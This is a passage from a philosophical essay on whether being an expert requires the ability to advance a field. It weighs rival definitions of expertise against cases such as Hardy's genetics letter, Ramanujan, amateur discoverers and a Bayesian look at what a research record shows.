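Even a healthy field may become harder to advance as it ages. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across several industries. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but they found that achieving this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

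The calculation treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues report that chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose enormously. Productivity must therefore have fallen, by about 6.8% a year on average, which halves it roughly every ten years. For crop seeds, productivity fell by about 5% a year.

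Suppose two chip engineers are equally able and equally well trained for their time, one working in 1972 and the other in the 2010s. If both were average for their period, the later engineer would add about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in a year as the earlier one. That would not make her an eighteenth as expert. But a definition that required a fixed amount of progress per year might count only the earlier engineer as an expert, even though the two were equally skilled.

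The figures don't prove that skill has stayed the same. For example, companies that hire many more researchers may have to hire less talented ones. Bloom and colleagues also measure progress in percentages, and a doubling today adds far more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1972 did. They admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But they also cite evidence that inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams, which suggests that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything.

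A defender of the definition can require less progress as a field gets harder. To do this fairly, they would need to know whether researchers are producing less because the questions are harder or because the researchers are less able. The obvious way to find out is to assess how well the researchers understand the field and reason about it, but a definition without the research condition would already use those qualities to identify experts.

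In some fields, most advances may soon come from machines. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the line of attack but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If machines outpace every mathematician, people who understand number theory will not get worse at it. On the ability reading, they will remain experts as long as there are open questions they could answer with enough time. But machines might answer all of those first and leave only questions that no human can solve. Croce's wording would then imply that the mathematicians had lost their expertise, even if they could still explain a theorem or find the mistake in a student's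 proof. They would have more left to do if progress is understanding. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that finding and checking a proof are only the first stages of solving a problem. Mathematicians then have to explain the result, absorb it into their own work and give it a settled place in the theory of the field, and Tao considers this last stage both the most valuable and the least suited to AI. But if AI becomes as capable as Tao assumes for the sake of argument, it will also get much better at explaining proofs. If it eventually did all of this better than people could, mathematicians would be much like the expert on syllogisms, with nothing to add to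 a subject they still understood.

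## People who advance a field by luck or from outside it

The expert on syllogisms, Ruth and the pathologist all seem to be experts who lack the capacity to advance their fields. They count against only one half of the research-based definition, the claim that every expert has this capacity. The other half says that everyone who has the capacity is an expert. Fileva accepts this second claim, but Grundmann rejects it because mathematicians have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in those subjects.

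An objector needs an example of a non-expert with the capacity to advance a field to refute the claim that anyone with this capacity is an expert. Many outsiders have made discoveries, but one discovery doesn't prove the capacity, and some of these outsiders turn out to be experts.

### Lucky finds

In September 1940 Marcel Ravidat, a teenage apprentice mechanic, climbed down a hole in a wood in south-west France with three friends and found the painted cave of Lascaux. Few archaeologists have added as much to the evidence about prehistoric art. If a record of contributions makes someone an expert, and new evidence is a contribution, then this discovery made Ravidat an expert on prehistoric art. The record reading therefore fails, because it is absurd to call him an expert for a lucky find.

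The ability reading doesn't count Ravidat as an expert, because his discovery of Lascaux was a fluke, so his case doesn't affect that reading. On Jaster's theory, an ability requires a high enough rate of success, and Ravidat would probably not have found another Lascaux if he had kept searching.

Most discoveries mix luck with skill. In 1964 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were testing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey when they picked up a faint hiss that was the same in every direction. They checked the equipment and removed some pigeons and their droppings, but the hiss remained. Then they heard that Robert Dicke's group at Princeton was preparing to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. In 1965 Penzias and Wilson published the measurement and left the explanation to Dicke's group.

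Penzias and Wilson needed expertise in radio astronomy to establish that the hiss was real, but they were lucky that it turned out to be the cosmic microwave background. They were not cosmologists, and they had answered a cosmological question they hadn't asked. They count as expert cosmologists in 1965 on the record reading but not on the ability reading, provided that the capacity to advance cosmology means more than being able to take measurements that cosmologists can use, which Penzias and Wilson could do reliably.

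### Amateurs

Galaxy Zoo is an online project in which volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. In 2007 one volunteer, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel, noticed an odd blob beside a spiral galaxy. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, followed up with optical, ultraviolet and X-ray observations. The blob was a cloud of glowing gas, but nothing visible in the galaxy was bright enough to light it. They argued that a quasar, the brilliant centre of a galaxy whose black hole is swallowing matter, had lit the cloud and then faded. *The Sudden Death of the Nearest Quasar* (2010) calculates that light takes 45,000 to 70,000 years to travel from the galaxy's centre to the cloud. The cloud therefore gave astronomers their first direct evidence of how a quasar changes over such a period.

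Van Arkel's case is much like Ravidat's. She was curious enough to ask about something that other people might have ignored, and she is the fourth of the paper's twenty authors. But the picture came up on her screen by luck, and she couldn't have found out what the cloud was.

The other volunteers are a bigger problem for the definition. More than 100,000 people classified almost 900,000 objects, and Lintott and colleagues say that the combined results were about as accurate as professional astronomers' catalogues. Each volunteer had a lasting ability to help establish the shapes of galaxies that nobody had classified. If such small contributions count as advancing the field, the definition makes all of them experts on galaxies.

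A defender could reply that the accuracy belongs to the group. Greco (2021), in *Virtue epistemology*, describes a view that knowledge gained from testimony is sometimes a joint achievement of the people who cooperate to produce it, and one could treat the Galaxy Zoo catalogue the same way. But the first detection of gravitational waves was also a joint achievement, and many of its thousand authors are experts. So the defender also needs to set a minimum size for contributions, which Croce never does.

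David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, explores as a hobby how far copies of a shape will cover a flat surface without gaps. In November 2022 he made a thirteen-sided tile, now known as the hat, whose copies kept fitting together without settling into a repeating pattern. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hobbyist Finds Math’s Elusive ‘Einstein’ Tile* (2023), he cut 30 copies out of card, then 30 more, and wrote to the computer scientist Craig Kaplan. Kaplan's program surrounded one hat with 16 rings of others before he stopped it. No known tile had gone beyond six rings unless it could form a repeating pattern. Joseph Myers, a software engineer with a doctorate in combinatorics, then took just over a week to prove that hats can cover the whole plane but never in a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for such a tile for about fifty years. *An aperiodic monotile*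 (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023) reports the result, with Smith as first author.

Smith's discovery was probably not a fluke. KTVZ reports that he had been interested in the problem since 2016, and his email to Kaplan asked whether the hat might solve it. His years of deliberate searching, and his recognising the hat when it appeared, are good evidence of skill. He soon found a second such tile, the turtle, and later, with his co-authors, a third, the spectre. These later finds are weaker evidence of skill than they look, because someone who had found the hat was already close to the others. Myers showed that the hat and the turtle belong to one continuous family, and the spectre is a modified member of it.

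Smith is therefore not a good counterexample. He is an amateur because nobody paid him, but he knows far more than most people about how shapes fit together, and he has the curiosity and perseverance that Croce requires. Intuitively, he is an expert at finding tilings but not at proving theorems about them, and the ability reading implies the same. Other amateurs have succeeded in the same field. Robert Ammann, a mail sorter, independently discovered one of Roger Penrose's sets of tiles in the 1970s, and Marjorie Rice, a Californian housewife, found a new family of tilings by pentagons in 1975.

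### Useful mistakes

In 1981 the physicist Nick Herbert submitted a paper describing a device, FLASH, for sending messages faster than light. A source would send one of two entangled photons to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice would measure either plane or circular polarization, and her choice would instantly affect Bob's photon. Bob couldn't tell from one photon which she had chosen, so Herbert proposed to pass it through a laser that would make enough copies for Bob to test for both kinds of polarization.

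Scientific American's *The Faster-Than-Light Telegraph That Wasn't* explains that the laser can't make the copies Herbert needed. A circularly polarized photon is an equal combination of horizontal and vertical polarization. The laser amplifies both parts, so Bob gets either all horizontal or all vertical photons, at random, and learns nothing about Alice's choice.

Peres recalls in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* (2002) that he refereed Herbert's paper, knew it was wrong, and recommended publishing it because he expected the search for the error to lead to progress. Soon afterwards Wootters and Zurek, and independently Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any device that makes a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Quantum encryption depends on this theorem. The other referee, Ghirardi, says in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*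 (2013) that Herbert's mistake led him to derive the theorem before them, in a report recommending rejection. The physicist James Park had already proved it in 1970, as *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017) points out, but few people had noticed.

Herbert knew a lot of physics, so he was hardly a pure crank. Clive, an imaginary crank, knows almost none. Every year he mails physicists a design for a perpetual-motion machine. Each contains a new mistake, and someone always learns something by finding it. Clive reliably causes progress, so he isn't just lucky, but he is not an expert in physics.

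Croce's definition excludes Clive because he never gives true answers. But a strict requirement of true answers could also exclude Newton, whose law of gravitation is slightly inaccurate. A defender who relaxes the requirement so that Newton counts as an expert needs another reason to exclude Clive.

### Mathematicians in other people's fields

Grundmann gives no details about his mathematicians, and some such cases are easy to answer. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash defined an equilibrium in a game as a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the 1970s biologists used a closely related idea to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Nash supplied a tool but had not answered any question in biology, so the biologists made the progress.

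G. H. Hardy, Ramanujan's host at Cambridge, is a harder case, because he answered a biological question himself. The statistician Udny Yule had doubted Mendel's theory of inheritance. He suggested that if a gene for short fingers was dominant, three people in four should eventually have short fingers. The biologist R. C. Punnett told Hardy about the remark, and in a letter to *Science*, *Mendelian Proportions in a Mixed Population* (1908), Hardy showed that Yule was wrong.

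Everyone has two copies of the gene, each either A (short fingers) or a (normal). Suppose that people with AA, Aa and aa occur in the proportions $p:2q:r$ and that a large population mates at random. In the next generation the proportions are

$$(p+q)^2 : 2(p+q)(q+r) : (q+r)^2.$$

Hardy showed that the proportions of AA, Aa and aa people, written $p:2q:r$, stay the same from one generation to the next exactly when $q^2 = pr$. After one round of random mating, the new proportions $p_1:2q_1:r_1$ satisfy $q_1^2 = p_1r_1$ whatever the original proportions were, so they stop changing. In his example, a population starts with one short-fingered AA person for every 10,000 aa people. The share of people with short fingers doubles to about 2 in 10,000 in the next generation and then stays there.

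This result, which the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg found independently, became one of the foundations of population genetics. *Stable populations and Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium* quotes the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards on its "embarrassing simplicity". Hardy began the letter by saying that he had "no expert knowledge" of the subject, which was probably true.

Luck doesn't explain Hardy's success. If Punnett had brought him ten more problems like this one, he would probably have solved most of them. He also gave a true answer to a disputed question in genetics. Even Croce's understanding condition may not exclude him, since it requires only a better understanding than most people have. Biologists had rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, and by 1908 most people would still not have known what a dominant gene was. Hardy relied on Punnett to bring him the problem but didn't need help solving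 it.

Hardy used mathematics "of the multiplication-table type", as he put it. Mathematicians learned nothing new from it, but people who studied heredity had reason to change their minds. A defender therefore can't easily claim that Hardy really advanced mathematics.

### Success through competence in the field

Virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities, suggests a way to exclude both Clive and Hardy. Ernest Sosa, one of its founders, compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, for instance if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. In the 3:16 AM interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa calls an attempt "apt" if and only if its success manifests the person's "pertinent competence".

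The research-based definition would then be that someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to contribute to its epistemic progress *through their competence in that domain*.

This requirement excludes Clive even if a contribution doesn't have to be a true answer, because the progress comes from the competence of the physicists who find his mistakes. A physicist who designed instructive mistakes on purpose would still qualify, and she should. With the same requirement added, the record reading would no longer count Ravidat as an expert.

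The revised definition also seems to exclude Hardy, whose success came mainly from his competence in mathematics. Sosa distinguishes competitive archers, who have almost no choice of shot, from hunting archers, who have to judge which shots to take. Hardy was like a competitive archer because Punnett had chosen the question for him. A geneticist also has to judge which questions are worth asking.

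This verdict is debatable. In his letter, Hardy needed some competence in genetics to state the assumptions behind his result, such as random mating and equal fertility, and to warn that characters linked to sex may behave differently. Geneticists now learn Hardy's algebra in their training, so a skill that belonged to mathematics in 1908 also belongs to genetics today. The revised definition needs a rule for deciding which skills belong to a field and how much of a success must come from them.

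### Is the revised definition circular?

If "competence in genetics" means expertise in genetics, the revised definition is circular, because it defines an expert as someone who can advance genetics through their expertise.

The defender can reply that competence comes in degrees. A second-year student has some competence in genetics, and an expert has enough to advance the field. Similarly, we could define a strong swimmer as someone who can swim the English Channel. This definition isn't circular, because we can explain what swimming is without mentioning strong swimmers. To avoid circularity too, the defender has to explain what competence in genetics is without mentioning experts.

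Sosa treats a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, which leaves open what a competent geneticist has to succeed at. If it is advancing genetics, Hardy may be competent after all, at least on problems that other people bring him. Requiring correct judgment across a wide range of questions in genetics, including new cases, avoids the circle and means that Hardy is not competent, because he would fail on most questions about cells or breeding experiments.

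However, the revised definition also makes the reference to progress unnecessary. Competence in this sense already excludes Ravidat, Clive and Hardy, as well as Denny, Loren and Yaos. Also requiring experts to be able to advance the field would then mainly exclude people like Ruth and the pathologist, who are competent in their fields and seem to be experts. Critics can therefore propose a simpler definition, based on competence alone, that excludes the outsiders equally well and includes Ruth.

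### Ramanujan

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras in 1913, when he sent Hardy pages of theorems, mostly without proofs. He was an outsider only in that he had no academic position. Fileva remarks that he was a mathematician before any institution recognized him, although laypeople had no good reason yet to think so. His discoveries came from competence in mathematics, so he easily meets the new requirement.

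Grundmann thinks Ramanujan did not understand what he discovered, because he lacked proofs, while Eder and Brössel count his insight as understanding. If Grundmann is right, Ramanujan meets only one of the two parts of Croce's definition.

A story told by P. C. Mahalanobis, who was a student at Cambridge with Ramanujan, partly supports both Grundmann and Croce. Mahalanobis read Ramanujan a magazine puzzle about a house on a long street, where the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction, which has further fractions nested inside its denominator, that gave the solutions for streets of every possible length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said that the answer clearly had to be a continued fraction, and that the right one had then come to mind.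 As Grundmann would expect, he couldn't explain where the fraction came from. But he had seen how a puzzle about houses was connected to a part of number theory, and seeing such connections is what Croce means by understanding.

Grundmann's description of Ramanujan is also harder to defend because his own definition of an expert requires reasoning well from evidence about the domain. If Ramanujan reasoned well from mathematical evidence, he must have grasped how some mathematical facts support others. Grundmann could answer that the evidence was numerical. Ramanujan did long calculations by hand, and someone who checks a formula in a thousand cases can have good evidence that it is true without understanding why.

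Ramanujan's mistakes suggest that he relied on more than numerical evidence. Some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong, and Hardy blamed this on Ramanujan's ignorance of the theory of functions of complex numbers, on which the study of primes depends. Numerical evidence would have supported these claims, because his formulas gave good approximations for the numbers that anyone could check by hand. Elsewhere he was right far more often than such checks alone would explain, which fits Eder and Brössel's view that he usually understood the mathematics he was working on.

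## Rival definitions and what they keep of the research condition

Whether competence alone can define expertise depends on what "competent" means. If it means only reliably giving true answers, then a person who knows nothing about the field except whom to ask counts as an expert.

### Why reliable answers are not enough

Grundmann calls such a person a free rider. In his example, Max can't do any complex mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question Max asks him. Max can therefore form true beliefs about all kinds of mathematical questions far more reliably than most people can, but he is plainly not an expert mathematician.

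Max is a harder case than Denny, the ski instructor who memorised the answers to a physiology exam, because Denny can answer only the questions on his list, while Max can deal with new ones. Once Max has built up a large stock of true beliefs by asking Andrew questions, he even seems to meet Goldman's 2001 definition, because Goldman allows experts to reach new answers by consulting outside sources. Defining experts by their knowledge instead of their true beliefs doesn't exclude Max either. Grundmann accepts that people gain knowledge from reliable testimony, so Max knows a great deal of mathematics.

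The research-based definition excludes Max because it requires understanding, which he lacks. Its defenders could also use him to attack the argument about Ruth. It seemed that Ruth and her inventive twin should both count as experts because people who rely on Ruth this year do no worse than people who rely on her twin. But people who rely on Max also do no worse than people who rely on Andrew, so if equally good answers make Ruth an expert, they should make Max one too.

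The two cases differ in where the answers come from. Ruth works hers out from the evidence exactly as her twin does, and the twin's extra creativity plays no part in this. Max's answers depend on Andrew's competence and would stop if Max could no longer reach him by phone. So critics of the research-based definition have to argue that an expert's answers come from the expert's own judgement, as well as being good.

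Grundmann's definition does this. Someone is an expert on a domain D at a time t if and only if:

- they possess more evidence about D than the majority do at t;
- their skills in reasoning from this evidence are better ("more conditionally reliable") than the majority's at t; and
- they are sufficiently competent about D on the basis of this evidence and these skills.

Reasoning is conditionally reliable if it usually leads to true conclusions when it starts from true premises. Max fails the second condition because he is no better than anyone else at reasoning from mathematical evidence. The pathologist, the expert on syllogisms and Ruth meet all three conditions.

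One could object that Andrew's word is itself evidence for mathematical claims, so Max has an unusual amount of evidence. But most people could infer "Andrew says so, so it's probably true" as well as Max can. A journalist who was unusually good at judging which mathematicians to believe would be harder to exclude. Grundmann could answer that she is an expert on mathematicians, not on mathematics, since he treats expertise in identifying experts as belonging to a separate domain.

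Grundmann still connects expertise with research. He thinks a good definition should fit eight platitudes about experts, including one, which he credits to Croce, about their typical contribution to progress. His definition fits this platitude because someone who has a lot of evidence and reasons well from it will often find something new if the field has open questions and she works on them. On his definition, she is still an expert even if she never finds anything new.

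Grundmann's definition depends heavily on the third condition, though, and doesn't specify how much competence is sufficient. In 1908 Hardy knew about Mendel's ratios and could reason from them better than almost anyone, so he arguably met the first two conditions for expertise in genetics, and only the third excludes him.

Historical cases show how unclear the threshold is. Grundmann wants to include Ptolemy, who could at least predict roughly where a planet would appear. Fileva doubts that Democritus, who held that matter consists of atoms, was an expert on the composition of matter, even if he had more true beliefs about it than any of his contemporaries. Scholz (2018), in *Symptoms of Expertise*, notes that Goldman later gave the example of an eighth-century doctor who could plausibly be an expert despite a huge number of false medical beliefs. If Grundmann lowered the threshold enough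 to include the doctor, he might have trouble excluding the phrenologist Gall.

### How much an expert may rely on other people

Fileva excludes Max differently, by requiring deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word. She adds the second condition because a layperson could gain true beliefs and understanding by carefully reading a lot of books, without becoming an expert. A coffee connoisseur has to be able to judge a batch by tasting it, and a pathologist has to know how to examine the tissue herself.

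Fileva doesn't specify what this independence involves. If the condition only rules out relying "entirely" on others, it is very weak, since Max can work out for himself that 91 is 7 times 13 and so isn't prime. He is still excluded because he lacks understanding, but the independence condition may not exclude him. Forbidding all reliance on others would be too strict, because the pathologist trusts the chemists who made her stains and the researchers who established which patterns of cells indicate cancer.

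Fileva also gives research ability a larger role than Grundmann does, since she treats it as sufficient for expertise. This fits awkwardly with her condition that every expert has deeper understanding, because together the two claims imply that everyone who can contribute to a field has deeper understanding of it. Hardy could contribute to genetics, at least on problems that Punnett brought him, but he had no deep understanding of it. Fileva would have to say either that he was an expert or that he had the wrong kind of ability. She could more easily drop the claim that research ability is sufficient, since successful researchers such as Shyler already meet her other conditions.

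Uygun Tunç's *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise* sets a more exact limit on dependence. It defines a scientific expert as a reliable informant, someone who asserts competently, honestly and completely when consulted about a scientific domain. Such experts may rely on instruments and colleagues, and sometimes they have to, because no one person can produce or check the best evidence. But they can't use another individual's competence as their *main* source, which excludes Max.

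An astronomer who uses a space telescope but couldn't calibrate it can still qualify. According to Uygun Tunç, she must be able to grasp how its images support her conclusion and have access to the results of other people's checks on it. Max, by contrast, doesn't grasp how anything supports Andrew's theorems.

In a large particle-physics experiment, no member can assess all the evidence, so Uygun Tunç treats the whole collaboration as "the expert". The collaboration can justifiably announce a result only if it has reliable ways of both producing and checking its evidence. The members who contributed substantially must also understand how the evidence supports the result and know whether the checks have undermined it. Max and Andrew are not such a group, because Max does nothing to help work out the answers.

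Uygun Tunç also gives a smaller example from 2020, in which psychologists with rival theories of stereotypes ran a study together. One side thought people spontaneously compare social groups by warmth and competence. The other thought people compare them by social and economic success and by how conservative or progressive their beliefs are, but not by warmth. The joint study found that people use warmth and beliefs as well as success. Earlier studies had missed warmth because of how they averaged the data, while the theory that included warmth had overlooked beliefs. Together the psychologists were a more reliable source than either side alone, because each side's commitments offset the other's.

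If groups can be experts, a group can have the capacity to advance a field even when no member has it alone. This doesn't help the research-based definition with the physicist who has analysed detector noise for thirty years without an original idea. Her collaboration advances physics, but a student who asks her about noise wants to know whether she is an expert herself, which the collaboration's achievements don't show.

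Uygun Tunç ties expertise to research more closely than Grundmann or Fileva does, but doesn't require originality. An expert needs the skills to produce or evaluate scientific evidence and to judge how reliable the methods behind it are. An enthusiast who knows many psychological theories and the best research methods wouldn't qualify if she couldn't explain why a method suits a particular question. Ruth could explain that for genetics, so she qualifies even though she has no new ideas.

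### Whether experts must be honest and helpful

Uygun Tunç's requirement of honesty is harder to accept. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel used to design experiments, including the hypotheses, predictions and measurements, and then make up the data instead of running the experiments. His fraud was exposed in 2011, and 59 of his papers were retracted. Goldman's 2001 definition would make Stapel an outstanding expert, because he knew his field and designed experiments skilfully. On Uygun Tunç's account he was not an expert, because he didn't inform people honestly.

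But Stapel's expertise helps explain why nobody caught him for so long. His invented results didn't arouse suspicion because they matched what the field's main theories predicted, and a forger ignorant of the field would have found that difficult. Uygun Tunç compares him to a doctor who uses medicine to cause disease, which Aristotle thought contrary to the nature of medicine. Yet a doctor who could poison patients without leaving a trace would be dangerous partly because she was an expert. Eder and Brössel also suggest that some experts betray the trust society gives them. It seems better to call Stapel an expert whom nobody should have trusted.

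Quast builds a wider set of duties into expertise. On his balanced account, someone is an objective expert in a domain, in contrast to a particular client, only if they are "undefeatedly disposed" to perform a certain service adequately for that client at the moment of assessment. "Objective" means the person has the skills, not just a reputation for them. "Undefeatedly" means they haven't lost the title by refusing to do the work, hiding the limits of their competence or failing to explain their results.

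The service determines the standard, the domain and the people with whom the expert is compared. For example, Quast says that most fluent German speakers are experts in German while on holiday in France, but that calling them experts becomes pointless once they are home. On this view, research is one service among many. A drug company that wants a new compound needs a chemist who can discover one, but a ministry that wants advice on editing embryos can rely on Ruth.

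Croce objects that expertise on Quast's account can't be objective if it depends on two relative things, the service and the client. This objection isn't decisive, because whether a person can mend a particular pipe for a particular family is a matter of fact, even though the family decides that the pipe is what matters. But the German example shows a drawback of Quast's approach, because the tourists' German doesn't change at the border.

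Croce is more convincing when he says that the duty to explain is too strict. A civil engineer may be able to rebuild a bridge and discuss it with other engineers but not explain the methods and risks to the public. The duty might even rule out one of Quast's own examples. Quast calls his father-in-law "our private expert" because he can mend the family's kitchen drain, but the father-in-law might not be able to say how he does it.

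Quast's "only if" also limits his account. It states a necessary condition, so the account can rule people out but can't show that anyone is an expert, and Quast says that he is not offering a full account of expertise. Croce's aunt Renata, who helps villagers to use Facebook, may meet the condition, but it doesn't follow that she is an expert.

### Doing without a single definition

Scholz thinks philosophers should look for symptoms of expertise instead of a reductive definition. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to describe aesthetic experience. A symptom in Goodman's sense tends to be present along with other symptoms, but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Scholz suggests that understanding is an important symptom of expertise. The capacity to advance a field could be another, in which case Ruth could lack it and still be an expert because of her other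 symptoms.

This approach works less well for disputed cases. When the symptoms of flu are unclear, a doctor can test for the virus. If something similar lies behind the symptoms of expertise, it makes sense to ask what it is, and the definitions are attempts to answer that question. If nothing does, there may be no answer to whether a person with only half of the symptoms is an expert. Scholz could accept this, since many useful words have vague boundaries. But critics of the research-based definition think Ruth is *clearly* an expert, and a list of symptoms doesn't show that unless we also know how much each one counts.

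Eder and Brössel decline to define expertise. They say that different experts are good at different cognitive tasks, such as acquiring evidence or understanding, and they don't want to rank the tasks. Pluralists go further and hold that "expert" names several roles, each with its own requirements.

In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (2024), Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce defend pluralism about moral expertise and describe two kinds of moral expert. Epistemic authorities, such as moral philosophers and hospital ethics consultants, help people think through difficult decisions. Skilled agents reliably act well but may not be able to say why. One of their examples is Julie, who is honest and kind and always does the right thing. When asked why, she may just shrug and say it was the right thing to do.

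Bina and colleagues argue that a community needs both advisers for complicated choices and people to imitate in everyday life. Someone can be suited to one role but not the other, as a philosopher might analyse euthanasia brilliantly and treat her family badly. A hybrid definition that required both abilities would leave the community with very few moral experts.

They also cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers, most of whom believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what it is. Almost 40% thought philosophers have better analytical skills on moral matters, while almost 50% thought philosophers also know better what is right. We would expect such disagreement if "moral expert" names more than one role, but also if it names one role and many philosophers are wrong about it.

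Croce divides experts into practitioners, innovators and people who explain things to novices, which is a pluralist account of expertise in general. This division counts the pathologist as an expert only by limiting the research-based definition to innovators, so adopting it means conceding that the definition doesn't cover all experts.

The argument about moral experts also gives limited support to this wider pluralism. Judging well and acting well are different achievements, and philosophers already distinguished cognitive from performative experts on roughly those grounds. But Ruth, Shyler and the pathologist are all cognitive experts, so the difference between Julie and an ethics consultant is no reason to think there are several kinds of expertise among people who judge.

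Ruth doesn't fit neatly into Croce's three roles either. She isn't an innovator, she doesn't treat patients, and she might be a poor teacher. A pluralist could add the role of adviser, but if every counterexample led to a new role, nothing could count against the view. The roles would then multiply needlessly, as Croce thinks Quast's domains do.

Pluralists also have to explain why all these people are called experts. The word doesn't seem to have several unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, because "Ruth and Shyler are both experts" isn't a pun like "The river and the high street both have banks." It isn't enough for pluralists to say that experts all serve some need of the community, because Max does too when he passes on Andrew's answers. To exclude him, they have to require for every role that the competence be the person's own, and a requirement that applies to every role looks like part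 of a general definition of "expert".

Pluralism explains fairly well what different experts are for, but it only partly answers what makes them experts. Bina and colleagues say they set out only to show that nobody needs to choose between the two accounts of moral expertise, not to solve the problems facing either.

### The definitions compared

The table applies the definitions to Ruth, to a pathologist with no ability for research, to the expert on syllogisms, to Ravidat as a supposed expert on prehistoric art, and to Max. It uses the ability reading of the research-based definition and assumes that Max has already collected many answers from Andrew. Quast's row shows only who fails his necessary condition, and Scholz's row shows only who has the symptom of understanding.

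| Definition | Retired scholar (Ruth) | Practitioner (pathologist) | Expert in a finished field (syllogisms) | Lucky discoverer (Ravidat) | Free rider (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-based | Not an expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| Goldman's 2001 definition | Expert | Expert | Expert | Not an expert | Expert |
| Grundmann: evidence and reasoning | Expert | Expert | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
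| Fileva: understanding and independent judgement | Expert | Expert | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| Uygun Tunç: reliable informant | Expert, if honest | Expert, if honest | Expert, if honest and if logic counts as a science | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| Quast: service to a client | Passes, if willing to advise and explain | Passes, if willing to explain | Passes, if willing to explain | Fails | Fails, because the competence is Andrew's |
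| Scholz: symptoms | Has understanding | Has understanding | Has understanding | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Pluralism | Expert, if advising is a role | Expert as a practitioner | Expert, if analysing arguments is a role | Not an expert | Not an expert, if every role requires one's own competence |

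## What a record of contributions shows about present ability

Someone who accepts one of these definitions still has to find out who meets it. A geneticist's capacity for new ideas can't be observed directly, but her papers are easy to look up. Her record can therefore be good evidence of expertise even if, as the objections to the record reading suggest, it isn't part of what makes her an expert. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its owner can drive, but people who lose their licences don't forget how to drive, and a licence issued in 1980 is poor evidence of its owner's eyesight today.

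### Status and reliability

Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a dilemma for anyone who advises laypeople to defer to experts. On the status conception, an expert is anyone with public standing as an authority on a subject. Laypeople can easily identify such people, but their standing is a weak reason to believe them, since they can have it despite being misinformed, biased or dishonest. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone who has usually been right about the subject in public. That is an excellent reason to believe them, but to check it, a layperson needs some independent way of knowing the right answers, and would then hardly need the expert.

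A record of contributions is as visible as a job title and harder to get without doing something. But it helps identify experts only if two doubtful assumptions hold: that people with good records can usually still advance the field, and that people who can advance it usually give sound answers.

### How much a notable result shows

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 trained chemists are able to advance chemistry. Over ten years, 60% of the able chemists produce a notable result, and so do 5% of the rest, through luck or other people's help. That makes 60 able chemists with a result and 45 others, so the chance that a chemist with a result is able is

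$$\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.05\times0.9}\approx 57\%.$$

For a chemist without a result, it is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.95\times0.9}\approx 4\%.$$

A chemist chosen without looking at their record has a 10% chance of being able. A result is strong evidence because it raises that chance to about 57%, but a university that hired only chemists with results would still be wrong about the other 43% and would overlook 40 of the 100 able chemists.

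These figures assume that everyone has a research job. If the chemists all taught full time, their chances of a notable result might fall by four fifths, to 12% for the able and 1% for the rest. A result would still raise the chance of ability to 57%, but the lack of one would lower it only to 9%. If heavy teaching hurt the less able more because they had depended on assistants and good equipment, a result would be stronger evidence of ability.

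A retired person's record is evidence of what they could do before retiring, and they may have lost that ability since. Suppose that half of the able chemists lose their ability within ten years of retiring, whether or not they ever had a result, and that nobody gains it. Both of the original figures then halve. Publishing nothing notable since retirement is only weak further evidence against present ability. If 5% of those who kept their ability publish something notable in retirement and none of the others do, ten years without such a publication lowers the chance that a chemist with an earlier result is still able only from 29% to 28%.

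| Situation | Chance of being able, with a notable result | Chance of being able, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Research job | 57% | 4% |
| Teaching job that hampers everyone equally (12% and 1% get a result) | 57% | 9% |
| Teaching job that hampers the less able more (12% and 0.5%) | 73% | 9% |
| Ten years after retiring from a research job | 29% | 2% |

The results also depend on what share of the group has the ability. If half of the chemists in research jobs had it, the figures in the top row would be 92% and 30%.

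The retired geneticists Vera, Helen and Ruth could have the same record of contributions. A short conversation about this year's journals would reveal that Helen has stopped reading them. It might not reveal that Vera could still have a new idea and Ruth could not, since both are up to date.

### What studies of scientific careers have found

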